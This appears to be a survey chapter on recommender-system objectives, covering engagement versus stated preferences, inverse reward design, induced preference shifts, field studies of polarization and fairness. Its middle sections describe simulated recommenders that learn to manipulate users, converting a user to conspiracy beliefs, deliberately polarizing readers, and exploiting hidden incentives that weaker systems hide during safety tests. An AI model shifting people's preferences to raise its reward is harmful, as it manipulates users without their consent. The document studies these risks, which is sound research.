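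A viewer's choices imply a *revealed preference* for a reality show. When asked, she gives a *stated preference* for documentaries. Her *considered judgement*, what she would say after reflection and with adequate information, is that she should have watched less of both. Considered judgement is the hardest of these to act on, because a ranking formula has to put some programme first and cannot recommend that she stop watching.

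Choices are useful evidence partly because people give something up to make them. Dana loses sleep to watch the show, whereas telling a survey that she likes documentaries takes no sacrifice. However, Stray and colleagues point out in the 2022 synthesis that behaviour can misrepresent what people want because of cognitive biases, missing information, coercion or lowered expectations. People also choose very quickly. On one of China's largest short-video platforms, the setting for *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a typical user is shown about 400 videos a day in roughly 1.8 hours, or one every 16 seconds on average, which leaves little time to deliberate.

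### Inferring value from a rare click

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) still relied on behaviour, but used one rare action to interpret all the others. They studied three days of data from millions of users on tweets that Twitter's algorithms sent as notifications. All three had access to the data through Twitter, where Belli worked, Milli was an intern and Hardt was a paid consultant.

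They treat value as a hidden variable $V$, which equals 1 if the person values the notification and 0 if not. The system should then maximize

$$\Pr(V=1 \mid \text{everything the person did})$$

Nobody can observe $V$, whether a user values a tweet, so the method needs an *anchor*, an action whose relationship to $V$ the designers are willing to assume. They use clicks on the "see less often" button and assume that nobody clicks it on a tweet they value, so $\Pr(V=1 \mid \text{see less often})=0$.

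The simplest version of the model also assumes that clicking the button depends on nothing except value. The people who click it are then a fair sample of everyone who did not value their notification, and their other actions show how such people behave. If people value half of all notifications, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(V=1 \mid \text{action}) = 1 - 0.5\times\frac{\Pr(\text{action} \mid \text{see less often})}{\Pr(\text{action})}$$

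If people retweet 2% of all notifications but only 0.4% of those where they click "see less often", the formula gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, so a retweet is strong evidence of value. But if they open 10% of all notifications and 30% of those where they click "see less often", the formula gives 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, which is impossible for a probability.

Something similar happened with Twitter's data, where the simplest model gave negative values for almost every action. Milli, Belli and Hardt set these values to zero. They found that people often open a notification to see what it is before deciding they want fewer like it. They therefore drew a network of which actions depend on which, and added links from opening a notification to clicking the button. The table compares some of the resulting probabilities of value, where 0.5 is the starting assumption.

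| Action | Simplest model | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification inside the app | 0 | 0.652 |
| Watching a video | 0 | 0.772 |
| Following a link | 0 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.358 | 0.932 |
| Staying more than 12 seconds | 0 | 0.948 |

The anchor has to meet three conditions for the full model to have a unique answer:

- Whatever else people have done, their chance of clicking "see less often" must depend on whether they value the tweet.
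- No other action may depend on that click. This is reasonable if it is usually the last thing a person does.
- Once someone has clicked the button, whether they opened the notification beforehand must add no further information about its value.

The model also requires estimates of how often people open notifications they value and ones they don't. Milli, Belli and Hardt made these estimates by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that people valued half of the algorithm's choices and none of the random ones. The second assumption is hard to believe, and they describe the procedure as a heuristic for getting a rough estimate.

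The full model can still capture patterns that a weighted sum of actions would miss. If someone opens a notification from the phone's home screen and then spends a long time on Twitter, the probability of value is 0.906. If they click on it when already in the app, the probability is only 0.641, presumably because they might have stayed anyway. Engineers can also refit the model when habits change. For example, watching a video became weaker evidence of value once Twitter started playing videos automatically.

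The high figure for replies is suspect, though, because people may reply when a tweet makes them angry, as Milli, Belli and Hardt acknowledge. Someone who can't resist an argument has little reason to click "see less often", so the anchor won't detect this. The researchers checked that the model's results made sense but did not compare them with what users said they valued, which they list as a further test. Until someone makes that comparison, "value" here means roughly how little a tweet resembles those that lead people to click "see less often".

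### Predicting survey answers

A platform can also survey a small random sample of users about particular items, train a model to predict their answers from their behaviour and the items' features, and use it to predict what everyone else would say. The predicted answer becomes another term in the ranking score, as on YouTube and Facebook. This only works if the question measures what the platform cares about and the people who respond resemble those who don't. In the 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues also warn that the predictions are proxies, which a company has to keep checking against new answers.

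*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the best public account of how well this works. It draws on a day-long workshop for 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions. Five of the seven platforms said they already used such surveys, and one reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

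A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in answers, but users might well notice the improvement because a ranking system picks from an enormous pool. If answers and predictions both follow bell curves, the top 1% of items under a perfect prediction would average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.2, they would average 0.2 × 2.67, or about 0.53, which is a fifth of the possible gain. The calculation assumes that the correlation holds for the most extreme items, where Goodhart's law is most likely to weaken it.

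Surveys can clarify what a user's action meant. If someone likes a picture of a singer at an awards ceremony, a survey question can establish whether they care about the ceremony, the singer or the dress. But the answers depend heavily on wording. Several workshop participants had found that users answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Nearly everyone chooses 4 or 5 on five-point scales, so YouTube has used a scale with one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones, ending in "absolutely outstanding".

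Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a company can exploit this sensitivity to wording by trying different versions until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. They mention a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. The resulting feed may have been better, but in such a case the company sets the goal and uses the survey mainly to present it as what users want.

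### Treating the objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a system should treat the reward formula its designers wrote as evidence about what they want, and interpret it in light of the situations they had in mind. In their example, a robot earns points for reaching a target and for keeping off the grass. Its designer never thought about lava and included no penalty for it, so the robot may drive into lava if it takes the formula literally.

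Let $\tilde w$ be the weights in the written formula, $\tilde M$ the environment the designers had in mind, and $w$ a candidate for the true weights $w^*$. Then

$$\Pr(w^*=w \mid \tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$\tilde\phi$ is the average outcome that the written formula produces in $\tilde M$, so $w\cdot\tilde\phi$ is how good that outcome is if $w$ is what the designers want. $P(w)$ is how plausible the candidate $w$ was beforehand, and $\beta$ is how good the designers are at choosing formulas. $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every formula they could have written. A candidate therefore becomes more plausible only if the written formula produces better outcomes, judged by that candidate, than the alternatives would have.

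In an invented example, a news app contains only articles, and its team can choose between formula X, which puts three useful articles on a screen, and formula Y, which puts one. The team chooses X. Later the app adds autoplay videos. Suppose there are three equally plausible accounts of what the team wants, and $\beta=1$.

| What the team wants | Points per useful article | Points per autoplay video | Probability given that it chose X |
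|---|---|---|---|
| Useful articles, with no view on videos | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Useful articles and no videos | 1 | −5 | 0.47 |
| Fewer useful articles | −1 | 0 | 0.06 |

For the top two rows, the fraction in the formula is $e^3/(e^3+e^1)=0.88$. For the bottom row it is $e^{-3}/(e^{-3}+e^{-1})=0.12$. Dividing each row's fraction by their total, 1.88, gives the probabilities. The team's choice makes it unlikely that they dislike useful articles, but it gives no evidence about videos, because neither formula could have shown any. A cautious system would hold the videos back or ask the team about them.

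In their 2021 agenda, Stray and colleagues suggested using inverse reward design to combine recommender metrics, but they reported no trial. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method only on simulated robots in grid worlds. When the robots planned for the worst plausible objective, they reliably avoided lava in the simple versions. They did worse when the terrain was scored from a classifier's labels, which is discouraging for recommenders because they rely on classifiers to score many values. Planning for the worst also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold, and a recommender that did this might suppress every new format, including ones its users would love.

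The method infers what the designers intended, so if they wanted people to stay up watching, it will help the system pursue that goal more faithfully. It would be more useful to someone like Dana if she had written the objective herself.

### Controls that few people touch

Controls let people specify at least part of the objective themselves, and an instruction such as "no sport" needs little interpretation. But few people use them. An estimate at Partnership on AI's 2020 workshop put the share at 1 or 2% of users. On most platforms in the 2024 workshop it was in the single digits, not counting the choice of whom to follow, though one platform had increased participation by as much as ten times.

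The Netflix engineer who commented on the 2019 essay by Vendrov and Nixon said that each app is a tiny part of a person's day, and that people want to use it for something now, not work on improving it for later. Only a small fraction of Netflix users even give ratings. Stray and colleagues add in their 2022 synthesis that many people do not know controls exist or what they do. Even "show less about football" is ambiguous, since it might or might not cover a political protest by footballers, and might apply for an evening or permanently.

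People who leave a control alone are not necessarily happy with the default. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, which came out in a lawsuit, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the option on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. This nearly fiftyfold difference could arise without anyone changing their mind about like counts.

A rarely used control can still improve everyone's feed if a model learns to predict who would use it and when. In 2022 Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. It used "lightweight" negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, to predict dislikes. When it added these predictions to its ranking, the survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, the measure of whether they led to useful political discussions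 rose by 4.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. Cunningham and colleagues, who report these results, warn that people also use controls strategically, for example by reporting posts to keep others from seeing them. This makes clicks on a control less trustworthy than answers from a random sample.

Participants at the 2024 workshop hoped that people might one day tell an AI assistant what they wanted to see, but doubted that users who ignored simple buttons would write full sentences. A live test in *Shape Your Feed* (2026) gives some support to both views. The system lets people steer their feed by talking to a language model, keeps a profile of what they dislike and blocks matching items. It reduced the amount of content people marked as disliked. The suggestion buttons alone raised clicks on the interface by 3.3% but did not significantly improve the feed.

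### The case for considered judgement

Clicks, quick survey answers and settings would probably all miss Dana's regret, because she felt it only after looking back over a month. The 2021 agenda by Stray and colleagues supports designing around such judgements, citing arguments from AI alignment, political philosophy and bioethics that informed, deliberate judgements are of higher quality than immediate ones. Some technology companies already use a version of this idea called the "regret test".

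The argument for considered judgement is that some errors have known causes, such as haste or not realizing how many hours one has spent. If people judge their viewing after these causes are removed, their judgement should count for more than the choices they made while tired. People still set the standard themselves, so nobody at the company has to decide what is good for them. The weakness is that reflection brings its own errors, including poor memory and a wish to look virtuous, which survey researchers call social desirability bias.

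In their 2019 essay, Vendrov and Nixon had proposed aiming for users' "extrapolated volition", meaning what they would want with more information and time. This is hypothetical, so nobody can observe it. A monthly review is an attempt to approximate it, but the system would still have to predict the result of that review for nearly every item it ranked.

When Vendrov defended optimizing for people's judgements on reflection, Shah replied with three stories of how it could go wrong.

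In one story, a company can afford to collect only thousands of careful judgements, and it trains a model on them. The model learns that encouraging people to do what they want is good, but sees no examples of the exceptions, so it strongly recommends posts that encourage suicidal people to kill themselves. In another, the people who gave the judgements are unlike the other users. They disapprove of mindless fun, so the recommender becomes nearly unusable for everyone who came for it. In the last story, the sample is representative, but people are bad at this kind of judgement. They remove all their "unvirtuous" fun, find the service dull and stop using it. Shah thought quitting would usually be a loss, since most people he knew liked these technologies or were neutral about them.

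Another commenter proposed mini-publics, small groups of citizens who deliberate on behalf of a wider population. Shah agreed that they might help, but said the system would still have to predict their judgements in most cases, and he didn't know how easy that would be. He also agreed that a goal such as bridging divides would probably not lead people to reject fun. But he could just as easily imagine it displacing political news, which almost always divides people, and leaving the public ignorant.

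Some of these problems have fairly ordinary remedies. A company can add predicted judgement to an existing score instead of ranking by it alone, keep its moderation rules against content that promotes suicide, and collect more judgements about the kinds of items for which the predictions are least certain. It can also choose raters at random and check the predictions separately for different groups of users. None of these measures is cheap, but platforms already do similar things.

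More data and better sampling would not help if people sincerely disown things that were good for them. Asking about the mix instead of each item might help. Dana may disapprove of every episode of her show and still say, on seeing a summary of her month, that two evenings of it a week would be about right. Another check, which is less exposed to people's wish to sound virtuous, is to look for behaviour that goes with considered approval. Someone replying to the Netflix engineer suggested giving less weight to what people watch late in a session, when they are choosing less actively, and seeing whether they then search for programmes more and rely on autoplay less.

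### Stated preferences on Twitter

The audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues compared engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

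Twitter users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets, and for political tweets they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Users' behaviour suggests a much stronger preference for the algorithm. In a long-running experiment cited by Cunningham and colleagues, people whom Twitter assigned to a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than others.

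Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each person's roughly twenty tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political groups than the engagement feed. But most of the improvement in the political measures came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. The share of political tweets that attacked the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side.

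Agan and colleagues argued that engagement algorithms pick up impulsive biases, and found that ranking by stated preferences on Facebook showed people less content from their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for political groups, and suggested that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate.

Nobody used the simulated feed, and it drew on a pool of only twenty tweets, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm. A platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. They gave quick answers about single tweets, so the experiment tested stated preferences and provides little evidence about considered judgement, such as whether someone would still endorse a tweet mocking their opponents after a month of reflection.

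### Evidence from inside the platforms

Companies are unlikely to follow users' stated preferences if this drives users away, but the evidence in Cunningham and colleagues suggests that it need not. Ranking by engagement does keep people on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram tried largely chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% and 10% respectively over three months. But adding other signals seems to keep people longer still. In one Facebook experiment, a random group of users got a feed with fewer penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts. They were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users after a month but were less active after two years, so a one-month experiment would have been misleading.

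Several platforms also said that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, though this depended on the question and on how they measured retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this correlation. They still recommend wider use of surveys about individual items, along with better measures of quality, as the most promising steps in the near term. They have a stake in this recommendation, since they include Stray, who had long championed surveys, and employees of platforms that might use them, though those employees were also in a position to know what their companies had tried.

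Survey answers about people's lives as a whole proved much harder to change. The review cites an internal Facebook survey of 100,000 people in 2018, which compared users of the new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. It found no difference in general well-being. Facebook had therefore tested its claim that the change would be good for people, but it did not announce the result. A participant from one platform said at the workshop that "a narrow scope works", and that reducing unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers is feasible, while raising their general well-being is quite difficult.

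### Looking further ahead

Milli and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Agarwal and colleagues that uses when people return to a platform to separate lasting usefulness from momentary engagement. Return times indicate what people value over longer periods better than clicks do, but people also return out of habit, as Dana did with her reality show every evening.

The value-ranked feeds that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested in 2025 started instead from a long questionnaire about what matters to people in life. They point out that what people want to see in a feed may not match their personal values. For example, someone who values humility may still enjoy watching boxers boast. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, notes that researchers also know little about how users weigh the things they value against one another,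 knowledge that a formula with weights requires.

According to Griffith's *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, the research group Forethought has proposed going back to considered judgement, with recommenders that optimize for what users would, days or weeks later, endorse having seen. The delay would give Dana time to notice that she was tired, but the recommendations could also change her tastes in the meantime, and her later approval might then be partly a result of their influence.

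## Objectives when the system changes what people want

If recommendations can change a user's tastes, telling a system to satisfy the user's preferences doesn't specify whether that means their current preferences or the ones they will have after months of use. The system can also score well by making the user easier to please instead of finding things they like.

A *preference shift* is a change in what a person wants that recommendations cause. People can learn from recommendations without such a shift. Someone who discovers a band through a playlist may want the same kind of music as before but know where to find more of it. Persuasion can change what people want, but it gives them reasons that they can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses their judgement, for instance by exploiting a fear or hiding its purpose. The boundary between persuasion and manipulation is disputed, and both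 produce similar click logs.

Suppose a music service adds a little jazz to Dana's playlists until she loves it. She never asked for this and nobody gave her a reason to like jazz, so it wasn't persuasion. But she is glad it happened, and a good music teacher might have done the same. If she learned that the service had picked jazz because its royalties were lower, she might feel manipulated, even though she enjoyed the music just as much.

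### Why planning ahead matters

Recommenders have traditionally chosen whatever is likely to get the best response now. But they are increasingly optimized for long-term engagement, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A planning recommender, which usually relies on reinforcement learning, maximizes the total response over many steps, so it can recommend something that gets a worse response today if that leads to better ones later.

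Suppose a music service recommends two tracks to Dana, who finishes a pop song with probability 0.5 and a jazz track with probability 0.3. Hearing one jazz track raises her probability of finishing the next jazz track to 0.9, while pop stays at 0.5. A short-sighted system plays pop both times and can expect 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 finished tracks. A planner plays jazz both times and can expect 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. If jazz had no effect on Dana's tastes, the planner would also play pop both times. It changes her tastes because doing so raises the expected number of finished tracks, although nobody instructed it to change them.

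If the service recommended conspiracy videos instead of jazz, the numbers could be the same, so the calculation cannot distinguish a welcome shift from an alarming one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Bob, who at first never wants to see conspiracy videos. The system loses 100 points if it shows him one while he dislikes them, but gains 100 points each time it shows him one after he comes to believe in them. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur and plans more than two steps ahead will always convert him.

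Judging every recommendation by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this. But if he already believed in conspiracies when he joined, the system would keep recommending them to him. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide which preferences should count, and found that each either led to undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice.

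### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that one apparent remedy, building only short-sighted systems, is harder than it sounds. A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by making better predictions or by changing its audience. It might alter people's interests or drive away those who are hard to predict. The paper calls the incentive to change the audience hidden if the system does not act on it.

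In one test, a simple program could take an action that lost it half a point now and gained it a full point on the next turn. The program was set to maximize only its score on the present turn, so it should not have taken the action. With ordinary training it didn't, but with population-based training it often did. This method trains many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Programs that happen to take the action tend to score higher over time, so the method copies them. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, failed the test in three of five runs even without this selection.

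Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This additional change appeared only in systems more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a weak system could pass a safety test that a stronger version would fail. To prevent it, the researchers rotated the systems among separate groups of users, so that no system could benefit from its earlier influence on a group. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

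In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, switching the training method while keeping the same goal made the users change more. This is the informative result, because the researchers had programmed the users to change. A company may have a similar effect on its users if it tries many ranking formulas and keeps the one that most improves retention, even if each formula optimizes only for short-term results.

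### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied planners directly in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). They define a system as exploiting user tampering if it ever makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect preferences. The service that taught Dana to love jazz also meets this definition, so the definition identifies influence whether or not it is harmful.

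In their simulation, a system made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five kinds of user. A strongly left-wing user, for example, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side made left- and right-wing users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

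The system learned to use this reaction. With left-wing users, it spent about a quarter of the session testing their responses to left-wing and centrist articles. It then mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. For the second half of the session, it recommended left-wing articles, which they were now more eager to read. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists did not react to opposing articles this way, so the system gave them what they already liked.

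Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended at random for ten rounds, then kept to whichever source had done best so far, and it earned similar rewards. Polarizing users therefore brought little extra engagement, yet the planner learned to polarize them every time it was retrained. A company could not assume that a system would avoid manipulating people just because manipulation gained little engagement, but it might also lose little by preventing it.

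### A penalty for unsafe shifts

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues proposed that companies estimate, before launching a recommender, how it would change users' preferences. Engineers would train a model on records of the items users were offered and the choices they made. The model would estimate a user's preferences at each step, and the engineers would check how well these estimates predicted the next choice. They could then simulate how the same users' preferences would develop with a new recommender.

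Because it is hard to define every bad shift, Carroll and colleagues name a few shifts they consider safe and penalize departures from them. One safe standard is the user's initial preferences. Another is what they call natural preferences, which the user would develop if the recommendations were random. If $x_t$ is the item the user chooses at step $t$, the system maximizes the expected total over all steps of

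$$V_{\text{current}}(x_t)+a\,V_{\text{initial}}(x_t)+b\,V_{\text{natural}}(x_t)$$

The three terms measure the same item's value under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. The weights $a$ and $b$ set how much the safe standards, the initial and natural preferences, count. In the experiments, all three terms counted equally.

Random recommendations would give Dana an even chance of hearing jazz first, so the objective uses her natural preferences to score a second jazz track at 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3.

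| Two recommendations | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop, pop | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Jazz, jazz | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

With the penalty, the planner plays pop twice and Dana never learns to love jazz. Krueger and colleagues had warned about this kind of solution. They thought it was often better to remove a system's incentive to change people than to give it an incentive to keep them the same, because people should be able to change their minds when they encounter good arguments or evidence.

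Carroll and colleagues tested the objective on simulated users who were more predictable, and so easier to engage, when they had certain preferences. The table shows average total scores.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planner | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
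| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planner, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary planner got the most engagement, but it drove users towards the same narrow set of preferences. Judged by their initial preferences, what they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The short-sighted system pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalized planner got about 30% less engagement than the ordinary planner, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. It got only about 8% less than the ordinary short-sighted system, which is closer to what companies have traditionally used.

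These results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers instead trained the planners on their estimated model of users, the penalized version still did much better, with a sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalized version.

In this design, the company's engineers would decide which shifts are safe, because they choose both the standards and the weights. Neither standard is neutral. An earlier recommender may have shaped a user's initial preferences, as in Bob's case. Random recommendations depend on the catalogue, so if a site is full of junk, its "natural" feed would be too. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a rough substitute for their ideal measure, which is how tastes develop when people can see and take in everything available. Users' considered judgement is not neutral either, since the shift may have influenced it.

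### What the simulations can establish

These simulations can show that a training method will exploit an opportunity to change people if one exists, but not whether the opportunity exists with real users, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a planner would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that not every real setting is like this.

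Kasirzadeh and Evans's result depends on people reacting against opposing views. They drew partly on a field experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, in which a month of exposure to such views made Republicans substantially more conservative but had no statistically significant effect on Democrats. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) notes that in other experiments, such exposure made people less hostile to the other side. In its simulations, more varied exposure heals divisions if people move towards the views they encounter, and can deepen them if people move away.

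### Evidence from real platforms

*Consensus or conflict*, a review published in September 2026, found that recommenders' effects on misinformation and radicalization vary with context, so field evidence does not support a single answer either.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that ranking can change political views. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose from 33.4% to 40.9%. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological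 feed had no comparable effect, and neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility between parties.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain the difference. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists. People who turned the algorithm off still followed the same accounts as before, so they kept seeing similar posts. However, the two groups may also have differed from the start, since only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default. The experiment shows that a commercial algorithm can shift opinions, but not that the shift increased engagement.

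Audits with test accounts can show what a recommender offers, but not how it changes people's opinions, because the accounts have no opinions to change. In *Normalizing toxicity*, published in November 2025, researchers created accounts for four invented types of user. Over five days, the share of misogynistic content on their "For You" pages rose alarmingly, from 13% to 56%. It then kept rising for two of the types, including one built around loneliness, while softer content began to replace the most overt material for the other two.

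Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested how recommendations affect people's opinions in four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of these, participants watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage on a site that resembled YouTube. After each video, some could choose from three videos on the same side and one on the other, while others got two of each. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarizing effect. The last experiment, which used sequences of increasingly extreme videos, also showed little sign of polarization. But the sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments cannot rule out slower changes or effects on a small, susceptible group.

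*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) compared YouTube's recommendations with real users' choices. Several bots copied the same person's viewing history for 60 videos. One bot then kept copying that person, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos on average, especially if the person they had copied watched a lot of far-right content. When a bot switched from far-right to moderate news, far-right videos almost disappeared from its sidebar within about 30 videos but stayed on its homepage longer.

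This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not leading most viewers to extremes in 2021 and 2022, when the viewing histories were recorded. It is weaker evidence about the period before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. Earlier recommendations may also have helped form the tastes that Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute to the users.

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, published in 2023, also found little change in attitudes. Showing people less from like-minded sources did not make their views less polarized, according to *Opinion dynamics* (2025). Gauthier and colleagues' result suggests one reason removing an influence after years of use might not undo its effects.

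In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues called the evidence on polarization "mixed". Americans who left Facebook in Allcott and colleagues' experiment became slightly less polarized, but people in Bosnia and Herzegovina who left social media for two weeks became more hostile to other ethnic groups, apparently because some had little contact with those groups offline. The synthesis covered radicalization separately, as a process in which a small number of people reject mainstream norms and may turn to violence. Recommendations had played a part in documented cases, along with chat rooms, personal relationships and people's own searches, but Stray and colleagues judged the more systematic studies too weak to show how much recommenders contributed.

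The later experiments are stronger, but none compared a planning recommender with a short-sighted one, so the main prediction of the simulations remains untested on real users. They also measure changes in individual users, but ranking can affect what people post as well. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post learn from ranking which messages will spread, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. An experiment that gives some users a different feed will miss much of this effect, because both groups still see posts written for the existing algorithm.

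## Fairness and diversity as objectives

Well-being and preference shifts concern the person who receives the recommendations, but recommenders also affect which musicians find listeners, which landlords find tenants and which arguments reach the public. Fairness concerns how a recommender distributes benefits and harms among the people it affects. Diversity concerns how varied its recommendations are. Pursuing either objective often involves similar changes, such as giving less space to popular items, but for different reasons.

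### Fairness to consumers, providers or both

Much research on algorithmic fairness has dealt with classifiers, such as a bank's model for approving loans. Equal treatment might mean that equally creditworthy applicants from two groups have the same chance of approval. Such tests assume that the bank can judge each applicant separately, decides once, and would give the same answer whichever loan officer asked. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021) explains why these assumptions fail for recommenders. Only one song can be ranked first, the system chooses again at the next visit, and the best song differs from listener to listener.

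Fairness to consumers, the people who receive recommendations, usually means that a system serves different groups comparably well. Researchers compare quality of service because the system, unlike the bank's model, does not approve or reject people. Rishabh Mehrotra and others found in 2017 that a search engine worked better for older users than for younger ones, but the gap almost vanished when they compared only similar queries. This shows that younger users typed queries the engine handled badly, so engineers know where to start. Ekstrand and colleagues do not take this to mean that the gap was harmless.

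Consumer fairness can also concern which items people get. A job site might satisfy women and men equally while showing women lower-paid jobs. Click data could easily miss this, because people can only click on what the site shows them.

Fairness to providers, the people who make or offer the items, usually means that equally relevant items get comparable chances of being seen. Unlike a loan applicant, who gets a yes or a no, a musician gets a share of listeners' attention across thousands of playlists, so a high position in one can compensate for a low position in another. But if an employer sees only one list of candidates, that list may have to be fair by itself.

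Joint fairness means fairness to both the users and the providers on a platform. A rental site should not show worse flats to tenants from an ethnic minority, and it should not send tenants with poor credit histories mainly to minority landlords. In lending, by contrast, researchers consider fairness to applicants but not to the bank.

### Must one group lose?

An engineer can add a penalty to the objective for any gap in recommendation quality between groups of users. Ekstrand and colleagues advise caution, because the system can reduce the penalty by giving the better-served group worse results. Good recommendations for one user do not use up anything another user could have had, and they are not usually the reason another user gets poor ones. Ekstrand and colleagues would rather engineers prioritize fixing whatever the system does badly for the under-served group.

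This objection is convincing for music or search, where any number of people can have the same item. It is weaker for jobs and flats, since only one applicant gets the flat and hearing about it early helps. In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues also cite a method that brings large gains to some users at a small loss to those already well served, and they leave open how far such trade-offs are inherent.

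Not closing the gap also has risks. In simulations by Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues, systems trained for the best average performance drove away users from under-represented groups. A company that tracked only average satisfaction might miss this, because the average can rise when dissatisfied people leave.

### Two artists and one top position

Providers compete because only one item can come first. According to *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking* (2019), researchers agreed much less on how to measure fairness in recommenders than in classifiers. Part of the difficulty is that recommenders turn predictions about single items into a ranked list, which can exaggerate small differences between items even if every prediction is right.

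Suppose artist A has a predicted relevance of 0.51 and artist B 0.49, and the first position gets twice the attention of the second. A system that sorts by relevance always puts A first. A then gets two thirds of the attention and B one third, although they are almost equally relevant. If A comes first in a share $p$ of the lists, A's share of attention is

$$\frac{2p+(1-p)}{3}=\frac{1+p}{3}$$

Setting this equal to 0.51 gives $p=0.53$, so A should come first slightly more than half the time if attention is to match relevance.

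| Rule | Lists with A first | Attention to A | Attention to B | Average relevance, weighted by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 100% | 67% | 33% | 0.503 |
| Alternating | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.500 |
| Proportional to relevance | 53% | 51% | 49% | 0.500 |

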